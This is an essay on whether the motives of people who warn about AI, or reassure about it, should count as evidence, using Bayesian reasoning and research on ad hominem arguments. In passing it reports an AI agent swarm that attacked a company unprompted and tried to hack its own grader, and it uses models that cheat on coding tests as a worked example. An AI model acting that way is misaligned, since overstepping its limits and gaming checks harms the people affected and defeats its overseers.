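# Whether the motives of believers should count as evidence in debates about AI outcomes

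## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People who disagree about how advanced AI will turn out often try to explain why their opponents believe what they do instead of answering their arguments. They say that someone who warns of disaster is advertising a product or restating an older fear, or that someone who offers reassurance is protecting an investment or cannot bear to consider the danger. Each of these remarks names a motive, meaning anything other than evidence that could lead someone to hold or state a belief, such as money, status, fear, loyalty or hope. The question is whether such a remark ever gives listeners a reason to change their minds about AI, and not just about the speaker.

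*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that the heads of two leading AI companies addressed the council on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said that, if managed poorly, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that "We could lose control of the future to AI". An Associated Press story from the same month, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, asked of such warnings, "What do they have to gain?" Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and that safety gave the largest firms a reason to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that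 the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models.

Nothing in that exchange is about whether AI is dangerous. It might still matter to someone who wants to know, depending on what the people who bring up the motive are claiming.

### Four claims that an appeal to motive may make

There are at least four, and people slide between them:

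- Falsity: what the speaker believes about AI is false.
- Insincerity: the speaker does not believe what he or she says.
- Discount: the speaker's word is worth less than the word of someone with nothing at stake.
- Harm: the statement does damage whether or not it is true.

President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. A hoax is a deliberate falsehood, so anyone who wants to check the accusation has to check both whether the warnings are false and whether the people giving them are insincere. The American investor Michael Burry also rejects the doomsday theories, and according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* he offers two explanations of why company heads spread them. Perhaps progress in AI has slowed and they want an excuse, or perhaps they want higher valuations before their companies go public. If progress has slowed, that is a fact about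 AI which people can check by measurement, and it would be evidence against imminent danger whatever the company heads' motives. The wish for a higher valuation is not a fact about AI, and company heads could have it even if the warnings were correct.

When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had tried to preempt this accusation. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, adding that executives express the same fear in private. Even if he is right about that, the executives could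 be mistaken about AI, since sincere people often are, and a liar can say something true by luck. A critic can also object without disputing anyone's sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting him set the pace for an industry whose race his own company is winning.

Rolfes's remark about investors is best read as a discount claim, as is one from the other side of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, told NDTV that "people like Jensen Huang", the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "have a large financial interest" in AI not slowing down. Neither remark implies that its target is wrong about AI. Reasoning from motives can also make a speaker more credible. An Axios article, reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), observes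 that most businesses have fought limits on competition while AI companies plead for them, and concludes, "Maybe we should believe them." Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told the Council that AI companies admit catastrophic risks. The word "admit" implies that such statements go against the companies' interests, whereas Rolfes took them as a pitch to investors.

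The harm claim is the easiest to mistake for an argument about AI. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, still fears catastrophe, but he also thinks the companies' talk does harm, because it dissipates the political will to act. So someone can fully believe the warning and still want the companies to stop giving it.

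For a listener who wants to know what to believe about AI, only falsity and discount matter. Harm is about the effects of speech, and a true warning can distract people just as a false one can. Insincerity is about a person's state of mind, and it matters to the listener only as a reason for discount, since a statement that the speaker does not believe is a poor guide to what the speaker knows. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, set all of these questions about the speakers aside when he said of the company heads at the Security Council, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." That is a judgement about AI, and whether it is correct depends on the facts about AI.

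### What the beliefs are about

The AI outcome is how the development of advanced AI turns out for people, anywhere from great benefit to human extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to people who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. He is surely right that choices affect the outcome, but what they can achieve depends on things that nobody can choose.

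Hidden technical facts are facts about AI that nobody can yet observe. Statisticians would call them "latent variables". Much of the dispute depends on three of them.

One is how hard it is to give very capable systems the aims that their makers intend, which researchers call the difficulty of alignment. Existing systems offer hints. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capability could have done catastrophic damage. But people want to know about systems that do not exist yet. Hinton says of AI trying to take over, "At present, we don't know how to prevent that", while Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely. These two statements are compatible, because calling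 alignment "hard" means little without specifying the systems, the methods and the time available.

Another question is how fast capability can grow once AI does AI research. Amodei says that this process, recursive self-improvement, has begun across the industry and, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Whether it would depends roughly on how much each generation of systems improves the next compared with how much harder the remaining problems get. Progress speeds up if the improvement is larger and levels off if the problems get harder faster. Early rounds, in which people still direct much of the work, do not establish how later rounds will go.

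Another question is whether people will be able to recover from AI failures. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, now sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees. According to *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, he thinks the dangers will not be sudden and people will have time to change course. People have recovered from every failure so far, but this does little to settle the disagreement, because Christiano is worried about systems stronger than the ones that failed.

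A prediction about AI outcomes combines technical facts with guesses about behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, notes that estimates of catastrophe are highly sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop, how difficult alignment is and how institutions will respond. Two people could agree on every technical fact and still give different estimates because one trusts governments more. A motive might bias either part of a prediction, and critics who allege a motive seldom say which part it biased.

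### Who expects catastrophe, and what each side says of the other

*The AI Risk Spectrum* collects estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe: 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 10–25% from Amodei, 10–20% from Hinton and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Some of them mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human power, so the estimates are not directly comparable.

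Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version of the question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean above the median. The audience at the public event, who had chosen to come and hear about the subject, had a median estimate in the 40–60% band before anyone spoke.

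Among those who offer reassurance, Huang sees virtually no chance that AI will end humanity by 2030. He objected to Hinton's 10% figure: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Others think the alarm is about the wrong danger. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat.

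Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists the motives that critics usually attribute to companies that warn about AI, and argues against all such explanations. Critics say these companies want to make their product sound powerful, draw attention away from present harms, or obtain rules that only large firms can afford, which critics call regulatory capture. People who offer reassurance about AI are usually accused of having a financial motive. Hinton accuses Huang of this, and Astral Codex Ten mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

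Sacks calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture. The blogger thezvi thinks Amodei's safety standards are woefully inadequate, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he attributes the hopeful half of Amodei's essay to what Anthropic's strategy requires: "He has to take this position". Critics have therefore found motives for both Amodei's alarm and his optimism, which should make a listener wonder how much finding a motive can establish.

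Some explanations of a belief do not involve a motive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. If that is why they worry less, the disagreement comes from differences in what people have read, and the remedy is to compare arguments.

### How much an observation should change a belief

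Since nobody can inspect a hidden technical fact, most listeners rely on testimony, which is a person's statement that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. To judge how much a motive should weaken testimony, we first need a way to measure the strength of any piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule provides one.

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then:

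new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for updating odds follows from the definition of conditional probability. If H is the claim and E is the observation, the probability of H given E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(E given not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds. P(E) cancels, so the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

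Suppose a damp patch appears on a ceiling. In houses like this one, the cause is a pipe in 20 cases out of 100 and the roof in the other 80, so the odds of a pipe leak are 1 to 4. The patch then grows during a week without rain. That happens in 90% of pipe leaks and 10% of roof leaks, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%. Counting houses gives the same answer. The patch would grow in 18 of the 20 houses with pipe leaks and 8 of the 80 with roof leaks, and 18 out of 26 is about 69%.

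Now the owner notices that the patch is brown. Suppose that half of all growing patches are brown, whichever leak caused them. Then 9 of the 18 houses with pipe leaks remain, and 4 of the 8 with roof leaks, so the odds are still 9 to 4. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, because it removes the same proportion of both groups. The colour may be striking, and a pipe leak may explain it well, but it doesn't favour a pipe leak, because a roof leak explains it equally well.

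What someone should believe after seeing evidence depends as much on their prior odds as on the likelihood ratio. If a piece of evidence for catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who began at 10%, the low end of Hinton's range, should move to about 53%, while someone who began at 0.01%, the ceiling of LeCun's estimate, should move to about 0.1%. They can agree on the strength of the evidence and still end up far apart, without either having a motive to resist it.

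Under the rule, discounting a statement is also different from treating it as false. If a speaker would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the ratio for that statement is 1 and the listener's belief should not change. The listener should move towards the opposite belief only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the speaker would be more likely to make the statement if it were false than if it were true. Showing that someone profits from making a statement does not by itself show that the ratio is below 1.

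People hold three main views on whether a believer's motives should count as evidence. Some hold that only the argument counts, and that a speaker's reasons for making it have no bearing on whether it is sound. Others hold that speakers who gain from being believed deserve less belief, because most listeners cannot check the argument and must rely on the person. Still others hold that psychology explains beliefs about AI better than evidence does, so even an honest believer with nothing to gain may have formed the belief for reasons that had little to do with AI.

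## The view that only the argument counts

People who hold this view think that a claim about AI, such as the claim that it is dangerous, should be judged only by the reasons for it, regardless of who makes it, why they make it or what they stand to gain. The best-known defence is "Bulverism", an essay by the British novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis, which Futility Closet (2023) excerpts.

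Lewis invented a man called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy then realises that "refutation is no necessary part of argument" (quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia, *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). He decides that he only has to assume his opponent is wrong and then explain the error.

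The father is right that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and anyone can check it. The third side is a straight line between two corners, and a straight line is the shortest route between two points, so the route through the other corner must be longer. The mother is also right that he is a man, but he would be a man whether or not the rule about triangles held, so her remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against the rule.

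Lewis allowed psychological explanations of a person's error, but he said "you must show that a man is wrong" before you explain why he is wrong. Explaining an error assumes that there is one. Jensen Huang, for example, sees virtually no chance that AI will end humanity by 2030. If he is mistaken, his financial interest in AI might explain why, but he would have the same interest if he were correct.

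Lewis also noticed that the method works equally well against every side. Suppose a motive did prove a belief false. One person says the chance of AI causing human extinction this century is above 1%, and another says it isn't. The first may want regulations that keep out smaller competitors, and the second may own shares in a chipmaker. The method would then prove both of them wrong, even though one of them must be right.

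This objection is decisive against using motives to show that a claim is false. It is much weaker against using them to discount what a speaker says, because two speakers can both be unreliable without both being wrong. The objection also applies to explanations that don't involve money. Someone who attributes fear of AI to childhood trauma, without first showing that the fear is mistaken, is open to the same charge of Bulverism.

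### The genetic fallacy and the kinds of ad hominem

Bulverism is closely related to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false solely by where it came from. An example of the genetic fallacy is arguing that the idea of machines taking over is false because it came from science fiction, when novelists can imagine something before it happens. People also commit the fallacy when they accept a warning solely because a Nobel laureate gave it. On this view, Huang's complaint that coming from a scientist doesn't make Geoffrey Hinton's 10% figure scientific is fair, but it applies equally to a reassuring figure from a chief executive.

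An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. The abusive kind attacks someone's character or intelligence, such as by calling a person a cultist for arguing that AI is dangerous or a fool for arguing that it is safe. The circumstantial kind points to the speaker's interests. Hinton's remark about Huang's finances would be an example if Hinton had offered it as proof that Huang is wrong. The same is true of the analyst Harrison Rolfes's suggestion that AI companies' warnings are meant to please investors.

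Poisoning the well means discrediting people before they speak, so that listeners dismiss whatever they say. President Trump did this when he called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, because anyone who warns of those risks afterwards already looks like a liar or a helper of China. A tu quoque, Latin for "you too", accuses speakers of not acting on their own words. An example is telling the head of an AI company that AI can't be dangerous because the company keeps building it.

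Some remarks about a person are legitimate even by strict standards. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, gives two cases. The person's character may be the subject under discussion, or the speaker may have offered their own authority as a reason to believe the claim. In the second case, a critic may ask whether the speaker is really an expert and whether other experts disagree. Garssen adds that asking whether a witness is biased seems highly relevant in court.

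The second case comes up often in the AI debate because many people defer to well-known forecasters. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how far readers should defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the risk is among the highest. It claims, among other things, that high confidence in a fast take-off, meaning a sudden jump in AI capability, would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments for it had significant gaps. The post criticises Yudkowsky's judgement by examining arguments, but it does so in response to people who had treated his judgement as evidence.

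### Why a checked argument makes the speaker irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that arguments should take priority over speakers. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely to be true and the teenager's 10%. Both then give full and equally good technical cases, which the listener understands, and the references check out. The geologist now has at most a small advantage.

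Someone who knows a speaker's credentials still has reason to hear the argument. If David gives a good argument about physics and Ernie gives a bad one, and Arthur then learns that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, David keeps nearly all of his advantage. Credentials add little, however, once a listener fully understands the argument.

Statisticians call this screening off: one piece of information makes another irrelevant. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. But someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

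Testimony works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it. An expert sees the evidence and forms a belief, and then tells other people. A listener who hears only the expert has to reason backwards from the statement to the evidence and from the evidence to the truth. A listener who has the evidence can skip the expert:

P(claim given argument and speaker) = P(claim given argument)

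A motive can distort what an expert believes or says about the evidence, but it can distort the evidence itself only if the expert helped produce or choose it.

Suppose 100 AI models are prone to cheating on coding tests and another 100 are not. An audit logs what each model did. The log shows cheating for 80 of the prone models and, because of misleading results, for 10 of the others. One auditor has nothing at stake and calls a model prone exactly when the log shows cheating. Another auditor, who sells software that prevents cheating, calls a model prone whenever the log shows cheating and half the time when it doesn't.

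If the independent auditor calls a model prone, it is one of 90 models, of which 80 really are prone, so the probability is about 89%. The seller makes the same statement about 90 of the prone models (80 with bad logs and 10 with clean ones) and 55 of the others (10 with bad logs and 45 with clean ones), so after her statement the probability is 90 out of 145, or about 62%. Her motive matters a great deal to a listener who has only her word. But it doesn't matter to a listener who has read the log:

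| What the listener has | Independent auditor says "prone" | Seller says "prone" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the auditor's word | 89% | 62% |
| The auditor's word and a log that shows cheating | 89% | 89% |
| The auditor's word and a clean log | Never happens | 18% |

The 18% comes from the 110 models with clean logs, of which 20 are prone. The seller calls half of those 20 prone and also half of the other 90, so 10 of the 55 models she calls prone really are, which is still 18%. Once the log is known, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so would any discovery about how much money she makes.

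### When the speaker matters again

The example works because the listener can read the log, the auditors know nothing that isn't in it, and nobody selected it, but each of these conditions can fail.

Many listeners can't check an argument's steps. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone who can't follow them, which puts that person back in the first row of the table. Listeners can also easily overestimate how well they follow. A later commenter on the essay points out that a partial check may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument, and that popular cranks often out-debate experts in front of audiences who think they understand the subject. "Just look at the argument" can be bad advice for these listeners, since the better debater may win them over.

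The speaker may also know things that the argument leaves out. Suppose the independent auditor has talked to the engineers. Among models with clean logs, she now labels 10 of the 20 prone models as prone, but only 9 of the 90 others. If she labels a model prone, the probability that it is prone rises from 18% to about 53%, even for a listener who has read the whole log. Whether she was selling something would also matter again. The first commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that this is normal, because the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Employees of AI companies see internal results that outsiders don't, so when Jacob Coxon says that executives at Anthropic privately fear the worst, outsiders have to decide how much to trust him.

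Yudkowsky accepts a version of this. He says that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than to the same statement from himself. He thinks a stronger argument can easily outweigh that advantage, and mentions that algebra let him find a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

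Selection is harder to notice. Suppose the seller runs the audit five times on each model and, if any run produces a log with cheating in it, shows her customers only that log. If the runs are independent, she will get at least one such log for nearly all of the 100 prone models. She will also get one for about 41 of the other 100, since a model with a 10% rate of misleading results has a 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, chance of passing all five audits. A customer who sees the log and doesn't know about the other four runs will think the model is 89% likely to be prone, when the correct figure is about 71%. The customer can verify every line of the log, but its value as evidence depends on how the seller chose it, and her motive is a reason to ask how she did.

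Both sides of the AI debate can report evidence selectively. A company that wants to reassure the public can publish only the tests its model passed, and a campaigner who wants to alarm the public can publish only the failures. Listeners who suspect this can ask for all the results or have someone else repeat the tests, instead of guessing about motives. If they succeed, the motive no longer matters.

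Some of the missing evidence about hidden technical facts doesn't exist yet. For example, Dario Amodei has warned about a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. People can check that the attack happened, but they can't observe what a more capable swarm would have done, so they have to judge that step for themselves or rely on someone else's judgement. Bare estimates of the probability of catastrophe, such as Hinton's and Yann LeCun's, are even harder to check because they don't include the steps behind them.

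People who have seen the same argument may honestly disagree for reasons other than different prior odds. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Change My View* that shared evidence can rationally push people further apart if they weigh it using different background assumptions. He supports a formal model with 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. If he is right, finding out which background assumption leaves someone unmoved by a good argument about AI may be more useful than looking for a motive.

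### Whether people treat a personal attack as a foul or as information

Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam treat a discussion as a procedure for resolving a disagreement, with rules that both parties have to follow. Under their "freedom rule", neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a claim or doubting one. On their account, someone who answers a claim by attacking the speaker breaks this rule, because the attack is an attempt to remove the speaker from the discussion before it has properly started. Psychologists and argumentation theorists have also tested how ordinary people respond to ad hominem arguments.

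*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the first experiment in the Amsterdam project. The researchers gave 92 Dutch secondary school pupils, most of them 16 or 17 years old, 48 short dialogues from domestic, political and scientific settings. In 36 of them the second speaker replied with an ad hominem argument, and in the other 12 with a sound one. The pupils, who had never heard of the ad hominem fallacy, rated each reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

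Pupils rated the ad hominem replies 3.75 on average and the sound replies 5.29. Direct insults scored lowest, at 2.91, followed by attacks on motives at 3.9 and the tu quoque at 4.45. In one of the scientific dialogues, a researcher doubts that smoking causes cancer, and the other speaker replies that the tobacco industry sponsors his research. Pupils were strictest in scientific settings, the only ones where they judged attacks on motives unreasonable. They more or less accepted such attacks in politics and at home.

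So the pupils' disapproval of motive attacks was fairly weak. The design may also have exaggerated it, because the instructions told pupils to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. A pupil who applied this to the researcher's claims about smoking would have had little reason to care about the researcher's funding. Garssen, van Eemeren and Meuffels published the whole project as a book in 2009. According to Garssen, the team found that people consistently judge clear violations of the rules unreasonable. He also says the team ruled out the possibility that people were only objecting to rudeness.

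*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (2013) measured belief instead. Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students at Birkbeck College in London 16 dialogues adapted from the Amsterdam materials. In one, a woman has recommended a contractor, and someone points out that her father-in-law owns the company. The students rated from 0 to 100 how convinced the listener should now be, and then rated how strongly the listener had believed their own opening statement.

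On average, belief in what the absent person had said fell from 0.50 before the attack to 0.37 after it. When the listener strongly believed at first that the contractor was a good choice, it fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Oaksford and Hahn found no significant overall difference between the ad hominem dialogues and a control in which the attack broke no rule. The control was about a scientist's integrity, and the attack was that she had twice tampered with her results.

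They explain the results with a Bayesian model in which an attack lowers the probability that the source is reliable. In one example, someone with no opinion about a company hears an apparently trustworthy person recommend investing in it, and becomes 99.5% confident in the recommendation. If the listener then learns that this person is a sociopath, and lowers the probability that the source is reliable to 50%, their confidence should fall to 75%. In another, someone who is already 80% sure that giving up smoking is a good idea becomes 99.9% sure when a doctor recommends it. If the doctor turns out to smoke, their confidence should fall only to about 92%. The more the listener knows independently, the less the attack should matter, which is a partial form of screening off.

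The experiment was small and used only one scenario for each kind of attack. With 32 students, failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there isn't one, and Oaksford and Hahn say more experiments are needed. Their model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averages, but they adjusted four of its values by hand to fit eight averages, which makes the good fit less impressive.

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, avoided that problem by deriving their predictions without fitting anything. They ran three experiments on the argument that something is bad because Hitler did it. In two, they used probabilities each participant had stated to calculate how convincing that participant should find the argument. In the third, they used frequencies they had given the participants. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well in both cases. This is better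 evidence that people treat facts about a source as information, although an argument about Hitler's policies is quite different from one about the motives of a living expert.

Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, started from the question of whether jurors can ignore evidence of a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to disregard it for breaking the rules of evidence. If people reasoned by procedural rules, an attack that broke one would not change their beliefs. They ran a version of the Amsterdam experiment that measured changes in belief, and concluded that the rule-based account could not explain the results and that people are extremely sensitive to whether an attack is relevant to the truth of the claim. From these results with everyday arguments, they infer that jurors are very unlikely to be able to switch this sensitivity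 off.

The two groups of findings are easier to reconcile than the researchers' disagreement suggests, because a person can consider a remark out of order and still learn something from it. Van Eemeren and his colleagues say, in a passage that Oaksford and Hahn quote, that what is reasonable and what is persuasive are not the same thing. A listener at a debate about AI might wish that nobody had mentioned a speaker's shares and still trust the speaker a little less.

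### Whether listeners should follow the rule

These experiments show how people reason, but not whether they should reason that way. Attacks on motives could contain useful information even if every pupil had called them unreasonable. Likewise, if every student had lowered their belief after hearing such an attack, they could all have been mistaken. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* acknowledges that data on people's judgements can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the rules help to resolve disagreements.

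Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that anyone who judges arguments by evidence must accept that ad hominem arguments are often legitimate. The auditors support him. For a listener who has only the seller's word, her business is relevant evidence, and a listener who ignored it would be 89% confident when the right figure is 62%. So the view that only the argument counts is wrong if it means that motives never carry information, but it is right about listeners who have the whole argument, can check it, and know how the speaker chose the evidence.

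A more practical case for the rule is that, even if motives carry some information, people may use it so badly that they would do better to ignore it. A motive is easy to allege and hard to disprove, and people look for motives mainly in those they already disagree with. Lewis said he had met the vice so often in fifteen years that he had to invent a name for it. Courts exclude some evidence of bad character even though it might be relevant, so a rule can make sense even when the evidence it excludes has some value.

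The strength of this case depends on how much harm the misuse does, which the experiments don't measure, and on whether people can follow the rule at all, which Bhatai and Oaksford doubt. The rule also works poorly for listeners who can't check anything. If the seller's customers can't read a log, her business is one of the few things they can use to judge her advice, and under the rule they would have to ignore it.

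## The view that speakers with an interest deserve less belief

Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone, or that it almost certainly won't, can't check the claim themselves, just as the seller's customers can't read a log. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, people with "no visibility into the labs" can only wonder whether those inside are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

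People who hold this view think that listeners who can't evaluate the arguments have to judge the speakers instead. They give less weight to the word of an interested speaker, someone who gains if others believe the claim, than to the word of someone who gains nothing. They consider the interested speaker less reliable because he or she is more likely to have made the same claim whatever the facts were.

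The main difficulty is that the people with the largest interest often know the most. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic involved "little interrogation" of where his claims came from, because journalists assumed that people who make the technology must know best. That assumption is too generous, but Coxon had seen things that his critics hadn't. Ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would also mean losing much of the available knowledge, so the view only supports believing them less. To justify believing a speaker much less, a critic has to show both that the speaker gains from being believed and that this gain has probably changed what the speaker says.

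### Three motives for warning about AI

A September 2026 Associated Press report on what AI companies "have to gain" from their warnings includes all three motives that critics usually allege.

One interest speakers may have is advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of business tasks such as accounting. The analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that the largest firms are presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, and for chipmakers and technology companies that might sign deals with them. The report, as it ran in the Los Angeles Times, adds that the companies used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* similarly claims that awe at AI's power attracts funding, but grants that many of those who warn are "true believers".

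Another alleged motive is distraction. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, listed the subjects that companies would rather not discuss: the environmental effects of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war.

The third is shaping the rules to suit the companies and exclude their rivals. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small US agency that tests AI models. He pointed out that the companies are promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who grades them, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works at Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, so he has a stake in how companies choose evaluators, and anyone who applies this view consistently should consider that too.

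These motives sometimes conflict. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason not to frighten them with new regulation. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, other commentators think company heads call for a slower pace to spend less on a race that nobody can win. So critics have explained the same warnings as a way to raise capital and to avoid spending it, much as they found motives for both Amodei's alarm and his optimism.

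### Whether warnings distract people from present harms

The distraction charge is usually an accusation about what company heads want, but it is easier to test as a claim about effects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
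- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the harms that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives have a lot of influence over policy, but tobacco and energy executives had it too, and typically used it to play risks down. As for the claim that companies turn discussion towards the future, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Gavin Newsom,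 the governor of California, signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one focused on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They grant that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

This is a good answer to people who treat distraction as obvious, but it relies more on individual cases than on measurements, and most of the cases date from 2023 and 2024. Public attention has changed a lot since then. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before. A surge like that could push other subjects aside or bring them along. The Contrarian thinks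 the talk of extinction helps companies avoid blame, but is also glad that more lawmakers now take regulation seriously. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His job there is a reason to check the paper's examples, which are public.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks the distraction is deliberate. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are using a new tactic, overwhelming the debate with possible future risks. But a true warning can also distract, so his theory does not show how likely those risks are. The Associated Press report calls them "potential" threats in the Los Angeles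 Times version and "unproven" ones in the ABC News version, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

### Who gains from reassurance

People who say the danger is exaggerated also have interests. Hinton pointed out that Jensen Huang has a financial interest. Huang took a phone call from President Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm. Huang added that companies can choose their own pace.

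It is now unclear whether Huang still works at Nvidia. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that Huang had resigned, but Wilcox (2026) called him "recently reinstated" in an opinion piece for the Blaze the following week. If Huang does stay away, people will be able to see whether his opinion of the danger changes, although any Nvidia shares he keeps would leave him with much the same interest.

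David Sacks dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and venture capitalists who invest in AI benefit when companies can grow without new rules. Politicians can also have an interest, because AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth and Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success.

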